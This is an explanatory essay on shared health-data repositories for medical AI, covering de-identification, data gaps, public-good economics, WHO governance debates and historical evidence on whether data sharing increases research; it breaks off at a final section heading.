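# Shared health-data repositories for medical AI: governance models, precedents and the case for a global public good

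## What is a health-data repository, and what does medical AI need from one?

A health-data repository is an organised store of data from many people, kept so that researchers other than those who collected it can use it. MIMIC-III contains critical-care records from more than 60,000 admissions to one Boston hospital. UK Biobank holds measurements, samples and records from about half a million British volunteers. According to *A Generative Approach for Semantic Auditing of Electronic Health Records* (2025), the American programme All of Us aims to include one million people, with an emphasis on groups that earlier research neglected. A repository's holder is the body legally responsible for it, which may be a charity, an agency, a hospital, a company, a trust or a cooperative. Its participants are the people whose data it contains, whether they volunteered or their records were included by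 law.

Developers of medical AI depend on health-data repositories because a model learns to read a scan or predict a relapse from large numbers of past cases, and hospitals, companies and states hold most of the records of those cases. Researchers in genomics, the study of whole genomes, have pooled data across borders since the 1990s. Some people now want to pool health data in general, as a global public good that researchers anywhere could use. Others want tighter control over who sees the data, or want the people and countries that supply it to get something in return.

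The data come in four main kinds. Health records contain diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and doctors' notes. They cover huge numbers of people, but clinicians write them for treatment and billing, so they are full of gaps. Scans and other images include X-rays, CT and MRI, photographs of the skin or retina, and microscope slides of tissue. A genome is the full sequence of a person's DNA, though many repositories hold a cheaper version that covers only a sample of the positions where people commonly differ. Trial data come from experiments on treatments, in which researchers measure everyone on the same schedule and record their outcomes. Trials include few people, however, and often exclude those who are pregnant or very ill. Watches and other wearables now add continuous signals such as the pulse.

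### From the clinic to the researcher

Most of the data in a repository begins as a by-product of care. A doctor orders a blood test, the laboratory enters the result, and someone adds a diagnosis code for billing. The hospital extracts thousands of these entries and translates its local codes into a shared vocabulary, so that a heart attack has the same code everywhere. It then removes names and other direct identifiers and sends the file to the repository's holder. The holder checks and documents the data and gives researchers access, which ranges from a free download to analysis inside a locked computing platform.

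The researchers are then making secondary use of health data, which means using them for something other than the care that produced them, such as research or AI training. The OECD gives the example of blood-test results from a large group of people, in which analysts might find early markers of liver cancer. Nobody took those samples for liver cancer research, and asking each patient for permission again for every new study may be impracticable. Volunteer projects such as UK Biobank avoid part of this problem because their staff take measurements for research from the start.

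### What remains when the name has gone

De-identified data have been stripped of names and other direct identifiers but may still be traceable to a person. Anonymous data cannot be traced to a person by any means that someone could reasonably use. People often mistakenly treat the two terms as synonyms.

Re-identification means working out whom a de-identified record describes, usually by matching it with other information. For example, a hospital might delete a patient's name, address and number but leave a record of a 43-year-old woman in a district of 80,000 people who has a metabolic disease that affects one person in 40,000 and was treated for depression in 2019. Her age and sex would fit about five hundred residents and the disease about two, but together they almost certainly fit only one. If the local newspaper once ran a story about a charity walk in her honour, anyone with both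 the story and the record can identify her and learn about her depression, which the story didn't mention.

The holder can make the record less precise. If it gives a region of four million people instead of the district, and "forties" instead of 43, about a hundred people in that region have the disease, and perhaps half a dozen of them are women in their forties. But researchers can then no longer use the record to find out whether the disease clusters around a particular factory or when it usually begins. This approach hardly works for some data, such as a genome, which is unique to its owner unless they have an identical twin. Whether a record counts as anonymous also depends on what other information is in circulation, which the holder does not control.

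Users often cannot tell how well a dataset was de-identified. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) examined 249 medical image analysis competitions held between 2018 and 2023. For 40% of the 458 tasks in these competitions, the organisers reported nothing about how they had de-identified the data.

### What developers need

Medical AI needs large amounts of data, and medicine has little by the standards of general AI. *Project Imaging-X* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 1,000 open medical image datasets released since 2000. Most held only thousands of images, while developers of general image models train on billions. One of the largest public collections of three-dimensional scans, CT-RATE, has 25,692 chest scans from 21,304 patients. Because expert labelling is expensive and privacy rules slow dataset creation,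 *Project Imaging-X* proposes merging the small collections into bigger ones.

Merging collections helps less than their combined size suggests, because many contain the same patients. *State of abdominal CT datasets* (Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues, 2026) counted 45 public datasets with 47,049 scans in total, and 51% of the cases were reused. CT-ORG, for example, takes 94% of its cases from LiTS, an earlier liver dataset. A model trained on LiTS and tested on CT-ORG would be tested mostly on scans from its training data.

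Variety in the data matters because a model can perform well where it was developed and worse elsewhere. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) pooled 171 studies of AI already in clinical use. Models used in the country or city where they were developed were right 82.9% of the time, against 77.3% for clinicians. Elsewhere, models were right 74.1% of the time, against 76.3% for clinicians, a difference that could easily be chance. The studies covered different diseases and hospitals, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the pattern is what one would expect if models learn local quirks as well as signs of disease. In CT, for example, Danaei and colleagues explain that hospitals differ in their scanners and in how they use contrast dye, and a model may mistake those differences for differences in anatomy.

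A model also needs reliable labels, the answers it learns from, such as whether a shadow is a tumour or where an organ ends. Experts disagree about such things, but for 74% of the competition tasks, Reinke and colleagues found no report of how much the labellers disagreed. Experts took part in the labelling for only 47%. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* covers 44 studies of software that looks for inflammation around the root of a tooth. In roughly four out of five, the researchers scored the software against somebody's reading of the same image, or against a standard they did not state. Software that agrees with a dentist about an X-ray may share the dentist's mistakes, and only two of the 44 studies checked the software against a later outcome.

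Follow-up can get around this, because what happens to a patient later can settle what the image showed. Prediction also requires follow-up. A developer who wants to forecast breast cancer five years ahead needs mammograms from women whose records continue for five years, and a one-off export from a hospital's scanner does not include those later records.

Finally, somebody has to test the model on data that its developer did not choose. Even an honest developer can make a model look more accurate than it is, for example by discarding noisy recordings before measuring accuracy. Public test sets are the usual remedy, but they become less useful over time. *InclusionMed* (2026) screened 388 candidate tests of medical AI, shortlisted eight, and kept four after rerunning them. It dropped three because the models' scores were clustered near the top. It also built a fifth test from 312 published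 hospital cases and kept it private. This is a difficulty for advocates of openness, because the questions in a public test can end up in training data.

### When a company keeps its data

*Data-hugging shields proprietary AI models from research that could disprove them* (Karpurapu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses Apple as an example of what happens without independent data. "Data-hugging" means not sharing data. The Apple Watch shines light into the wrist and records how the reflection changes with each pulse, a signal called photoplethysmography (PPG). Using recordings from Apple's own study of about 141,000 people, the company's researchers reported that a model could estimate a person's age from PPG with an average error of about three years, compared with seven to ten years for other groups. Outsiders cannot access the recordings or the model.

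Karpurapu and colleagues could not rerun Apple's test, so they built the closest substitute they could. UK Biobank has PPG readings from 170,624 participants, taken at the finger between 2006 and 2010. The better of two neural networks trained on these readings estimated participants' ages with an average error of 5.24 years, compared with 6.98 years from guessing the average age for everyone.

This is weaker evidence against Apple than the paper's tone implies. Each UK Biobank reading is a single pulse, reduced to 100 points, from someone roughly between 40 and 70 who was sitting still. Apple had wrist recordings that ran for up to three years, from adults of all ages, and more signal per person could well give a better estimate. Karpurapu and colleagues concede the differences in sensor and age range and doubt that these explain the gap, but they cannot show that they don't. An error a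 quarter below the guess is also not quite the near-random result they describe.

Their stronger point still holds despite these objections, because nobody outside Apple can find out who is right. They chose age only because they could attempt it with public data. The claim that matters to patients is that the watch detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, and no public dataset is good enough to test it. We would learn little about that claim from a failure on age, since, as they say, the two problems are quite different.

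Outside checks sometimes find serious faults. More than half of American hospitals deployed a model from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) report in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that an independent evaluation found the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Karpurapu and colleagues want a neutral body to run a few large public test sets, much as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face-recognition software from competing vendors.

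### Who is missing from the data

A large, open repository can still leave out most of the world. Reinke and colleagues found American data in 70% of the competition tasks they studied, Chinese data in 16% and African data in 1.0%. Relative to its population, North America appeared almost sixteen times too often. Danaei and colleagues traced 75.3% of the abdominal scans they studied to North America and Europe. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* lists 35 public skin-image datasets, with more than 70% of contributors in North America, Europe or Oceania. Only three include skin-tone labels, so developers using the others cannot directly check whether a model works as well on dark skin as on light.

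Research on health records is also unbalanced. *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (2025) reports that Africa has 18.6% of the world's people but produced 2.5% of the publications in 2024, while South Asia has 24.2% of the people and produced 1.8%. In genetics, more than 80% of studies include only people of European descent, according to Onuh's *AI in healthcare risks could exclude 5 billion people*, which cites the broadcaster Deutsche Welle.

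Eye care looks better mainly because of China and India. A quarter of the 192 datasets that *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found behind commercial eye-care products came from low- and middle-income countries, nearly all of them from those two. China and India are also the exceptions in research papers. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Could AI widen global health inequalities?* (2026) reports on a count of 6,362 papers on AI in eye care, of which China produced 28.7%, the United States 19.3%, and India the third-largest number. The researchers behind the count caution that it shows where research happens, not who gets the tools or whether they help.

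India's case suggests that a country short of shared health data can choose to change that. In 2024, its medical research council and partners released 1,000 images of mouth lesions from six cancer centres, along with each patient's age, gender and ethnicity. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (2026) describes the project, whose leaders would like to extend it into a "South-South Data Commons" among poorer countries.

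There are also gaps by age and disease. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) analysed the health questions that researchers use to test chatbots and found that only 4.6% explicitly concerned people over 65, who see doctors more often than any other age group. Malaria accounted for 0.21% and tuberculosis for 0.13%, though the two diseases together kill more than 1.8 million people a year.

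Public files on approved devices give little evidence of whether any of this reaches the clinic. Companies that sell AI devices in the United States publish summaries through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, cite a review of 692 devices in which 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the test data, while 81.6% gave no ages and 99.1% gave nothing on income or other social circumstances. Reporting of race and ethnicity has since improved. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found it in 15.5% of the summaries for 2024.

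Salih and colleagues also report a rise in evidence of fairness, such as results broken down by group, from 12.8% of summaries in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025. These percentages are inflated because the team excluded 586 of the 1,105 summaries for lack of any relevant evidence. Across the full set, only about 12% had evidence of fairness.

Test data are just as scarce. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 devices and found that manufacturers had put no testing or validation data online for 88.6% of them. Where a summary gave a sample size, the median was 300. Missing details in a summary do not prove that a company tested its device on a narrow group, since the FDA may have seen more than the public has, but they leave a hospital unable to judge whether the device suits its own patients. Abulibdeh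 and colleagues point out that American clearance often opens the way to use in poorer countries, so whose data a repository holds, and who may test a device against them, also matter outside the United States.

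## In what sense can health data be a global public good?

People who want countries to pool their health data often call the data a global public good. In everyday speech, the phrase just means something that benefits everyone. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that everyone is free to use, either because nobody can exclude others or because nobody does. Health data meet the first condition fairly well, but they meet the second only if their holders let everyone use them.

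### The economists' definition

The American economist Paul Samuelson formalised the idea of a public good in 1954. When two people share an ordinary good such as bread, their portions add up to the total (x₁ + x₂ = X), whereas each person sharing a public good has all of it (x₁ = x₂ = X). In a 1955 article quoted in KEI's *Social Goods*, he gave the examples of an outdoor circus and national defence. He called the public good a "strong polar case" and thought that many real government activities blended the two kinds of good.

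Samuelson's equation captures non-rivalry, meaning that one person's use of a good leaves no less for anyone else. Modern textbooks add non-excludability, meaning that nobody can keep others from using it. According to Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, the economist Richard Musgrave first combined the two in 1969. Thirty years earlier, he had explained why such goods tend to run short. When many people pay for a service they all enjoy, any one of them can pay less without noticeably affecting it, but if they all do so, the service shrinks. Economists now call this free riding.

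Stiglitz, then chief economist of the World Bank, extended the idea of a public good to the whole world in *Knowledge as a Global Public Good*. His example is a mathematical theorem, which is as true in Africa as in Australia. A teacher who explains it still knows it afterwards, and once it is in print nobody can stop others from using it. Stiglitz adds that even where people can be excluded, excluding them is wasteful because an extra user costs nothing.

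Health data are easier to withhold than published knowledge. Once a journal reports that a drug raises the risk of stroke, anyone can act on the finding, but whoever runs the server holding the underlying prescriptions and hospital records can refuse access to them. The records are still non-rival, unlike tissue samples, which researchers use up, as *The Value of Data* points out. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, give medical records as an example of data that many firms could use at once. They explain that firms often don't share their data because a company may hoard data it fears a competitor would use to displace it. Society then loses the other uses.

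*How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods*, by Kaul, Conceição and colleagues, defines a good as potentially public if it is non-rival, non-excludable or both, and as public in fact if it is available for all to consume. Basic education is public in fact in most countries, although a school could easily turn pupils away. By the same reasoning, a dataset can become public or stop being public without any change to its contents. *Public Goods and the Public Domain* (2004) likewise describes the public domain as an institutional arrangement that does not follow from the nature of information.

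Kaul and colleagues consider a public good global only if its benefits reach all countries, people and generations. They also mention a looser test, under which a good must benefit more than one group of countries and not discriminate against any population or generation. A repository with almost no African patients would probably fail even this looser test.

### Clubs, commons and public property

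People often say "public good" when they mean one of three other things. A club good is non-rival, but its providers can limit access to those who pay or belong, as at a private swimming pool. UK Biobank works somewhat like this, since it charges approved researchers for access. It is more open than most club goods, though, because researchers anywhere in the world can apply.

A commons is a resource that a group of people share and manage under agreed rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities do this with fisheries, forests and irrigation water. *Sustaining Dryad* (2026), a study of an open repository for research data, follows Ostrom in stressing that a commons depends on how people produce, manage and govern the resource, not merely on free access to it. The fishing communities Ostrom studied needed rules because a fish that one boat catches is gone for the others.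 Overuse is less of a problem for a data commons, which needs rules mainly to protect participants and to keep contributions coming in.

Health data that a state owns are public property but not necessarily a public good, because the state may withhold them or sell access to a single company. Charities and companies can also provide public goods, and Kaul and colleagues describe the belief that public goods are state-provided as a widespread misconception. Ownership of health data is also hard to define. *Ownership of individual-level health data, data sharing, and data governance* gives the analogy of a house that one person owns while another has the right to live in it for life. A hospital may similarly control a file in which the patient still has rights.

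### A dataset that no country would build alone

Suppose ten countries could use a shared dataset that costs $12 million to build. Five rich countries would each gain $4 million from it, and five poor countries would each gain $1 million. Together they would gain $25 million, more than twice the cost, but no country would build the dataset alone, because even a rich one would spend $12 million to gain $4 million.

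They could set up a repository and charge for access. Splitting the cost ten ways gives a fee of $1.2 million. That is more than a poor country would gain, so the poor countries stay out and the holder is $6 million short. The holder then raises the fee to $2.4 million, which the rich countries pay. This covers the cost, but the poor countries lose $5 million of benefit. Excluding them saves nothing, because the dataset costs $12 million however many countries use it. The net gain is $8 million instead of $13 million.

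If the holder charges only the rich countries, each still pays $2.4 million and comes out $1.6 million ahead, and the poor countries also get their $5 million of benefit.

Free riding can still undermine this arrangement. If one rich country pretends to have no use for the data, the other four can pay $3 million each and still come out ahead, while the fifth gets $4 million of benefit for nothing. If three countries try it, the remaining two would have to pay $6 million each, and they would refuse. But health data, unlike national defence, are excludable, so a holder can refuse access to a rich country that won't pay and still admit poor ones for free. Strictly speaking, the result is a club that charges by income, though it excludes only countries that can pay their share but won't.

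The example oversimplifies by measuring benefit in money. A poor country may value the data at $1 million because it has little to spend, even if they would save more lives there than in a rich country. The example also treats the cost as a single payment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that data, unlike oil, go stale. Medical records age as treatments and scanners change, so the ten countries would have to agree to pay again every few years, and each time they would face the same temptation to free ride.

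### What an extra user costs

The example also assumes that additional users cost nothing, which critics of the label have good reason to dispute. Each new user increases the risk that data will leak or that someone will re-identify a participant. Suppose each additional country adds $300,000 in vetting, computing and expected harm to participants. Admitting the five poor countries would then cost $1.5 million and bring $5 million of benefit, so it would still be worthwhile. If each country added more than $1 million in costs, excluding them would be the right decision.

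Economists have studied a version of this trade-off for official statistics. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) treats privacy protection and accurate statistics as competing public goods. An agency can add random noise to its published figures so that nobody can infer much about any one person. More noise gives everyone in the database more protection but makes the figures less accurate for everyone, and the agency has to choose one level for all. *Suboptimal Provision of Privacy and Statistical Accuracy When They are Public Goods* (2019) models what happens if a private company makes the choice. The company pays participants for just enough loss of privacy to satisfy the customer who values accuracy most and ignores the benefit to everybody else, so the figures are less accurate than they should be.

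So a loss of privacy does not by itself rule out wider sharing, and a market that prices privacy can still lead to too little sharing. This reasoning, however, relies on a measure of how much privacy each publication uses up. Such a measure exists for statistics published with added noise, but there is none as precise for releasing individual records.

Supporters of openness reply that refusing to share also harms people. *Global healthcare fairness*, an article excerpted on the Living Library website, argues that the risk to privacy will never be zero and that society has to settle on an acceptable level. It adds that withholding data especially harms developing countries, which the databases already tend to leave out. This is a good argument against demanding perfect safety but a weaker one for free downloads, because a holder can often get most of the benefit with less risk by letting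 approved researchers analyse the data on a secure platform. The people who bear the risk may also not be the ones who benefit. Kickbusch and Prainsack (2023), in *Against data individualism*, add that data about others can harm people, so even those who never joined a repository have a stake in how its holder runs it.

Repeated use can also make data less informative. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* (Thompson, Wright and colleagues, 2020) shows that the number of false findings grows when many teams test hypotheses on the same dataset. At the usual threshold, a test of a false idea comes out positive one time in twenty. If twenty teams each test a different false idea, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of them will get a positive result. The paper discusses several corrections, all of which have difficulties. For instance, someone has to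 keep count of the tests, which is easier if researchers must apply for access than if they can download the file anonymously. Data are also partly rival when the questions in a public AI test end up in training data, because one user's carelessness makes the test less useful to everyone else.

### Who can use the data, and who gains

Free access to health data is of little use to a hospital without the computers or analysts to use it. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem for AI. In a foreword, Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, distinguishes between "open", which describes a system's licence, and "public good", which describes whom it benefits. People may still be unable to use an openly licensed system if they lack the data, computing power and expertise needed to run it. The Digital Public Goods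 Alliance, which certifies open software, data and other digital tools, had not recognised any AI systems by the time of that report.

Stiglitz had already answered part of this objection. He writes that a public lake is still public even if people have to spend money to fetch its water. Similarly, a country's lack of analysts is a reason to train analysts, not to restrict the data. This is right under the economic definition. But being available to download isn't enough to make a repository a *global* public good under Kaul and colleagues' definition, which also requires the benefits to reach people. In the ten-country example, each poor country's $1 million benefit might be zero until somebody pays for staff and computers.

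People can also use the word "public" while disagreeing about who should gain. In the 1990s, scientists sequencing the human genome met in Bermuda to agree on how quickly to release their data. *Bermuda 2.0* recounts that some participants from Europe and Japan worried that release within 24 hours would stop government-funded scientists from obtaining patents. They saw the public good as drug development by companies, while others saw it as the open data. *Secondary Use of Health Data in Canada and the European Union* finds similar confusion today. Canadians debate whether health data are personal property, a collective good or an economic resource, and ministries work from different answers.

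Matheus Falcão, a Brazilian health-law researcher, objects that the free flow of data favours large companies and rich countries, which are best placed to build products from it. Falcão's *Laying the foundations for a collective approach to health data* says that privacy law and AI regulation both ignore the economic value of pooled data and so do nothing to share that value. Kaul and colleagues write that a global public good may be cheapest to produce in a poor country, but that the country ends up worse off for helping unless richer countries compensate it. A poor country that pays to digitise its hospital records for a global repository would be in this position.

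The most useful response is to judge access, control and benefit separately. Kaul and colleagues do this with their "triangle of publicness", which covers who consumes a good, who takes part in decisions about it and how fairly its benefits are spread. If the ten countries agreed to charge only the five rich ones, their dataset would do well on consumption. But if votes were allotted by payment, those five could leave out malaria, and the dataset would do badly on decisions and probably on benefits. A repository can give free access and still return some of the gains. Stiglitz suggested that inventors could pay something back for what they take from the world's stock of knowledge.

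### The WHO's attempt to agree on the phrase

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, was early to call data a public good, and the first of its 2020 data principles commits it to treating them as one and releasing them when this is safe and ethical. In 2021, during the pandemic, WHO tried to win wider agreement that health data are a global public good. It commissioned the Open Data Institute, a British data-policy non-profit, to prepare material for two international summits.

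The institute interviewed leaders in global health data and found that they recognised the idea, but several unresolved underlying debates kept them from agreeing to open health data or build shared infrastructure. It warned of a cycle in which everyone agrees on high-level principles that nobody can put into practice, and urged participants to confront the disagreements openly.

It also found the textbook definition "unhelpful" for health data, which may be too sensitive to open to everyone but can still benefit everyone. It proposed that the public good should include the institutions, technologies and processes that keep the use of data ethical, equitable and reusable. This allows a well-run repository with controlled access to qualify, but the label no longer shows whether outsiders can get access. A government could apply it to a system that serves only its own companies, unless someone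 also checks who decides and who benefits.

Each summit drew more than 800 participants from 126 countries, and after the second they drafted a statement of commitment to health data as a global public good. The organisers seem to have understood that access would not be enough. WHO's *Health Data Governance Summit September* (2021) lists investment, infrastructure and skills among the things needed before anyone can benefit. But a WHO draft call for public comment, *Health Data as a global public good* (2021), also described health data as a "strategic asset", which is in tension with treating it as a public good because governments usually guard their strategic assets.

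IAP (2022), a global network of science academies, made a narrower claim that is easier to defend. It argued that health data should count as a global public good in pandemics and other global emergencies, because data from any one place affect the response everywhere. The University of Oslo's *Data solidarity in the commons* gives the example of scientists in South Africa and Botswana who detected a new coronavirus variant in November 2021. Every country had an immediate use for that information. The argument is harder to make for ten years of one hospital's mammograms, which are valuable mostly to those who can train a model on them.

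Five years after the summits, governments still disagree about the questions the Open Data Institute told them to settle. Health Policy Watch's *As WHO Debates Global AI Regulation, States Clash Over 'Data Sovereignty'* reports that at the WHO's Executive Board in February 2026, Cameroon, speaking for the African Region, called for rigorous ethical governance. The region feared that foreign companies would harvest data from poorer countries and sell the resulting products back to them. Barbados wanted countries to treat health data as a "national asset" under local control. *Artificial intelligence needs better health systems to reduce inequalities* regards such reluctance as understandable in countries that have gained little from the datasets they contributed to.

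Campaigners had hoped the meeting would lead to a global resolution on health data governance, but Transform Health complained of cautious statements and few commitments in its *Reflections from the 158th WHO Executive Board meeting*. At the World Health Assembly in May, Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, called for health data to be a "common good" and for states to lead digital systems independently of big corporations. The WHO's secretariat is due to submit a draft digital health strategy for 2028 to 2033 to the board in January 2027.

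## Does sharing data lead to more research?

Stiglitz argues for openness on the assumption that society loses when people cannot use existing knowledge. Economists have measured that loss in three cases where access became easier at a known date. None of these studies involved patient records, but each had a comparison group, which the usage figures for medical repositories lack.

### Genes that a company sequenced first

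Around 2000, the public Human Genome Project was racing Celera, Craig Venter's company, to sequence the human genome. The public project posted its results online within a day of producing them. Celera published its draft in 2001 but restricted the use of genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use Celera's data for non-commercial research but could not pass them on, and commercial users had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access rather than wait for the public project, which they knew would sequence the same genes. It had done so by 2003, which put all of Celera's genes in the public domain.

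In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2010) followed the 1,682 genes that Celera had held, about 6% of all known genes. By 2009, these genes had an average of 1.2 papers each on their links to diseases or other traits, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for about 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

Celera's genes may have been less interesting to begin with, because the public project had first targeted genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease. Williams found that scientists had published less about Celera's genes even before 2001, and so made two further comparisons. The first followed each gene over time and showed that papers on a gene increased in the first year after Celera's conditions lapsed and stayed at the higher level. The second compared the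 1,047 Celera genes that the public project sequenced in 2002 with the 635 it sequenced in 2003. Earlier interest in a gene did not predict the year it was sequenced, so the two groups should have been similar. Yet scientists remained less likely to have linked the 2003 genes to a trait, though the gap was statistically clear only in some years. The results are consistent with one extra year of restrictions causing a permanent loss of one year of research. Williams estimates the overall loss at 20 to 30%.

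Williams's estimate may overstate the loss to science as a whole. A researcher put off by Celera's terms could have studied another gene instead, which would lower the amount of research on Celera's genes and raise it on the others. Williams also does not try to judge whether the world would have been better off without Celera. Many observers think competition from the company pushed the public project to aim for 2003 instead of 2005. If they are right, accepting the restrictions was part of what it took to get the genome sooner. Health data raise the same problem, since a company that had to share everything might collect less.

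### Cheaper mice and cheaper satellite images

A dispute over laboratory mice gives some evidence on that worry. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled two techniques for engineering mice: Cre-lox, which lets scientists switch off a gene in chosen tissues, and Onco, which produces mice prone to cancer. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), researchers had to buy costly licences and report their progress to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999 DuPont signed agreements with the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, after which academics needed only a one-page form and a small fee.

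Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, studied 2,171 engineered or naturally mutated mice. They counted citations to the paper that first described each mouse, because scientists who use a mouse usually cite its paper. The agreements covered 130 of the mice. Most of the others came from a technique whose patent holder did not enforce its rights, and these served as the comparison group. Annual citations to the papers on the DuPont mice rose by 30% relative to the rest. The gain was 22% in the first three years after an initial adjustment period and 43% later, so the agreements did more than release a backlog of delayed research.

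Most of the extra research came from newcomers. Citations by senior authors who had not cited that mouse before rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among existing users could be due to chance. The new papers also had keywords not previously linked to the mouse, which suggests that research moved in new directions. Scientists did not seem to create fewer Cre-lox and Onco mice afterwards. This is reassuring about academics, who also make mice for their own experiments, but it is weaker evidence about a company deciding whether to pay for a dataset. The sample of affected mice is also small and includes only 28 from Cre-lox.

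The third case involves data from Landsat, a NASA programme that has photographed the Earth from space since 1972. Between 1985 and 1995 a private operator charged $4,400 per image and prohibited buyers from sharing them. The government then took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) examined about 24,000 papers. Clouds and technical faults had left some parts of the world with many good images and others with few, so easier access should have helped research on the well-photographed areas more. Papers on those areas roughly tripled relative to the others, though from a low level, since the average area had only 0.15 papers a year.

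Authors from lower-ranked universities and from outside the rich countries gained most. Authors new to Landsat studied 3,982 places that nobody had covered with its images before, compared with 1,965 for established users. The newcomers often studied places closer to home. One Chinese team used the images to study freshwater snails that spread an infectious disease in Sichuan. The evidence on new places is weaker than the main estimate because it compares one period with another, and science was growing quickly in China and elsewhere anyway. The main estimate holds when Nagaraj and colleagues leave out Chinese locations. But Landsat is a single case, and its price cut came at the same time as permission to share, so we can't tell which mattered more.

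Research grew in the mouse and Landsat cases even though access was not fully open. Academics still had to fill in a form to get a DuPont mouse. Landsat images became free online only in 2008, after which downloads rose substantially, according to *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*. A health repository could therefore vet its users and still get much of the benefit, as long as its fees and paperwork did not deter people with small budgets.

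### The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold

Advocates of shared data for AI often point to the Protein Data Bank, founded in 1971, which stores the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Scientists work out these shapes by experiments such as firing X-rays at crystals. Deposits were voluntary at first. In 1989 an international body of crystallographers published guidelines for depositing structures, and most journals eventually refused to publish a structure unless the authors had deposited it.

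The archive now holds more than 230,000 structures. Berman and Burley, in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, estimate that producing them again would cost nearly $23 billion. This is a rule of thumb. RCSB PDB's *Impact*, a web page from the archive's American data centre, multiplies the number of structures by an assumed $100,000 each. The results could be worth far more or less than that. Sharing the structures costs far less than producing them. In 2023 the American centre spent about $420 to check and archive each new structure, and about $10 a year to keep it.

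A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines how the chain folds. Scientists had tried for decades to predict the shape from the order. Google DeepMind trained its AlphaFold system on the archive's structures, each of which paired a known sequence with its known shape. It also used public collections of protein sequences, according to EMBL, the European laboratory that helps manage some of them. AlphaFold2 came first in a 2020 prediction contest, often matching the accuracy of lower-resolution experiments. A public database now offers predicted shapes for nearly every protein sequence in UniProt, the main catalogue. Two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and acknowledged the archive's contribution to their work.

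There is no comparison group, because we can't observe how biology would have developed without the Protein Data Bank. But the link between the data and DeepMind's result is unusually direct, and DeepMind could hardly have repeated fifty years of experiments itself. Because the data were open, nobody had to guess in advance who would find them useful. Structural biologists, for whom the archive was built, now probably make up less than 1% of its users.

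Berman and Burley want drug companies to contribute too. They estimate that companies keep at least 100,000 structures of proteins bound to potential drugs as trade secrets, and argue that AI for drug design may depend on releasing some of them. Burley leads the American data centre, so he has an interest in a bigger archive, but Karpurapu and colleagues make a similar argument about Apple's recordings.

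Protein structures, unlike medical records, are not personal data, so the archive can let anyone download everything and use it without restriction. A hospital that did this with its records would put patients at risk of re-identification. AlphaFold is therefore better evidence for pooling data and checking them to a common standard than for letting anyone download health records. An approved team could have trained the same model on a secure platform, although other teams might then have found it harder to build rivals such as RoseTTAFold.

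Protein structures are also easier to pool than medical records. Journals could require scientists to deposit structures because the scientists wanted to publish them, but hospitals have no need to publish their records. Medical records vary between hospitals, partly because of local billing codes, and go out of date, whereas a good protein structure from 1980 is still useful. Experts may also disagree about the right answer, as they often do when labelling scans.

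### Papers and AI models from medical data

UK Biobank publishes the most detailed usage figures. By 30 September 2025, according to its *Report and Financial Statements*, more than 22,000 researchers in over 60 countries had worked on about 5,000 projects and published more than 18,000 peer-reviewed papers. UK Biobank also counts more than 750 patents, about 100 clinical trials and 400 policy documents based on the data. About 3,000 researchers were using its analysis platform each month. These figures predate the 2026 leak of participants' data, after which UK Biobank planned to reopen access in stages, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026).

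Many of the recent projects are AI models. One, published in 2025, used blood tests and body measurements from more than 60,000 participants to estimate when a person will develop any of 38 diseases, from arthritis to dementia. Another predicts more than 1,000 diseases before diagnosis. Karpurapu and colleagues also used UK Biobank to train a model that checked Apple's claim about age. Counting papers or patents would undervalue that kind of work, which is useful because it tests someone else's result.

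These totals do not measure how much research resulted from openness. Without UK Biobank, some of the 22,000 researchers would have used another dataset, and others would have collected their own. Williams could estimate what would have happened to Celera's genes without restrictions, but a list of publications provides no such estimate.

MIMIC, the Boston intensive-care database, is available to researchers who complete a training course and sign a data use agreement. GRADE Working Group's *AI-Assisted Paper Mills Are Flooding Health Research Databases* (2026) describes a study by Spick and colleagues of papers based on 36 health datasets between 2014 and 2025. Spick and colleagues used trends from before 2023 to forecast the number of papers based on each dataset, then looked for datasets that had far exceeded the forecast since generative AI became widespread. They identified nine, including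 MIMIC and UK Biobank, as likely targets for paper mills, businesses that mass-produce papers for sale. In 2025 there were 23,005 papers based on the nine datasets, about twice as many as forecast.

### Why more papers can mean less knowledge

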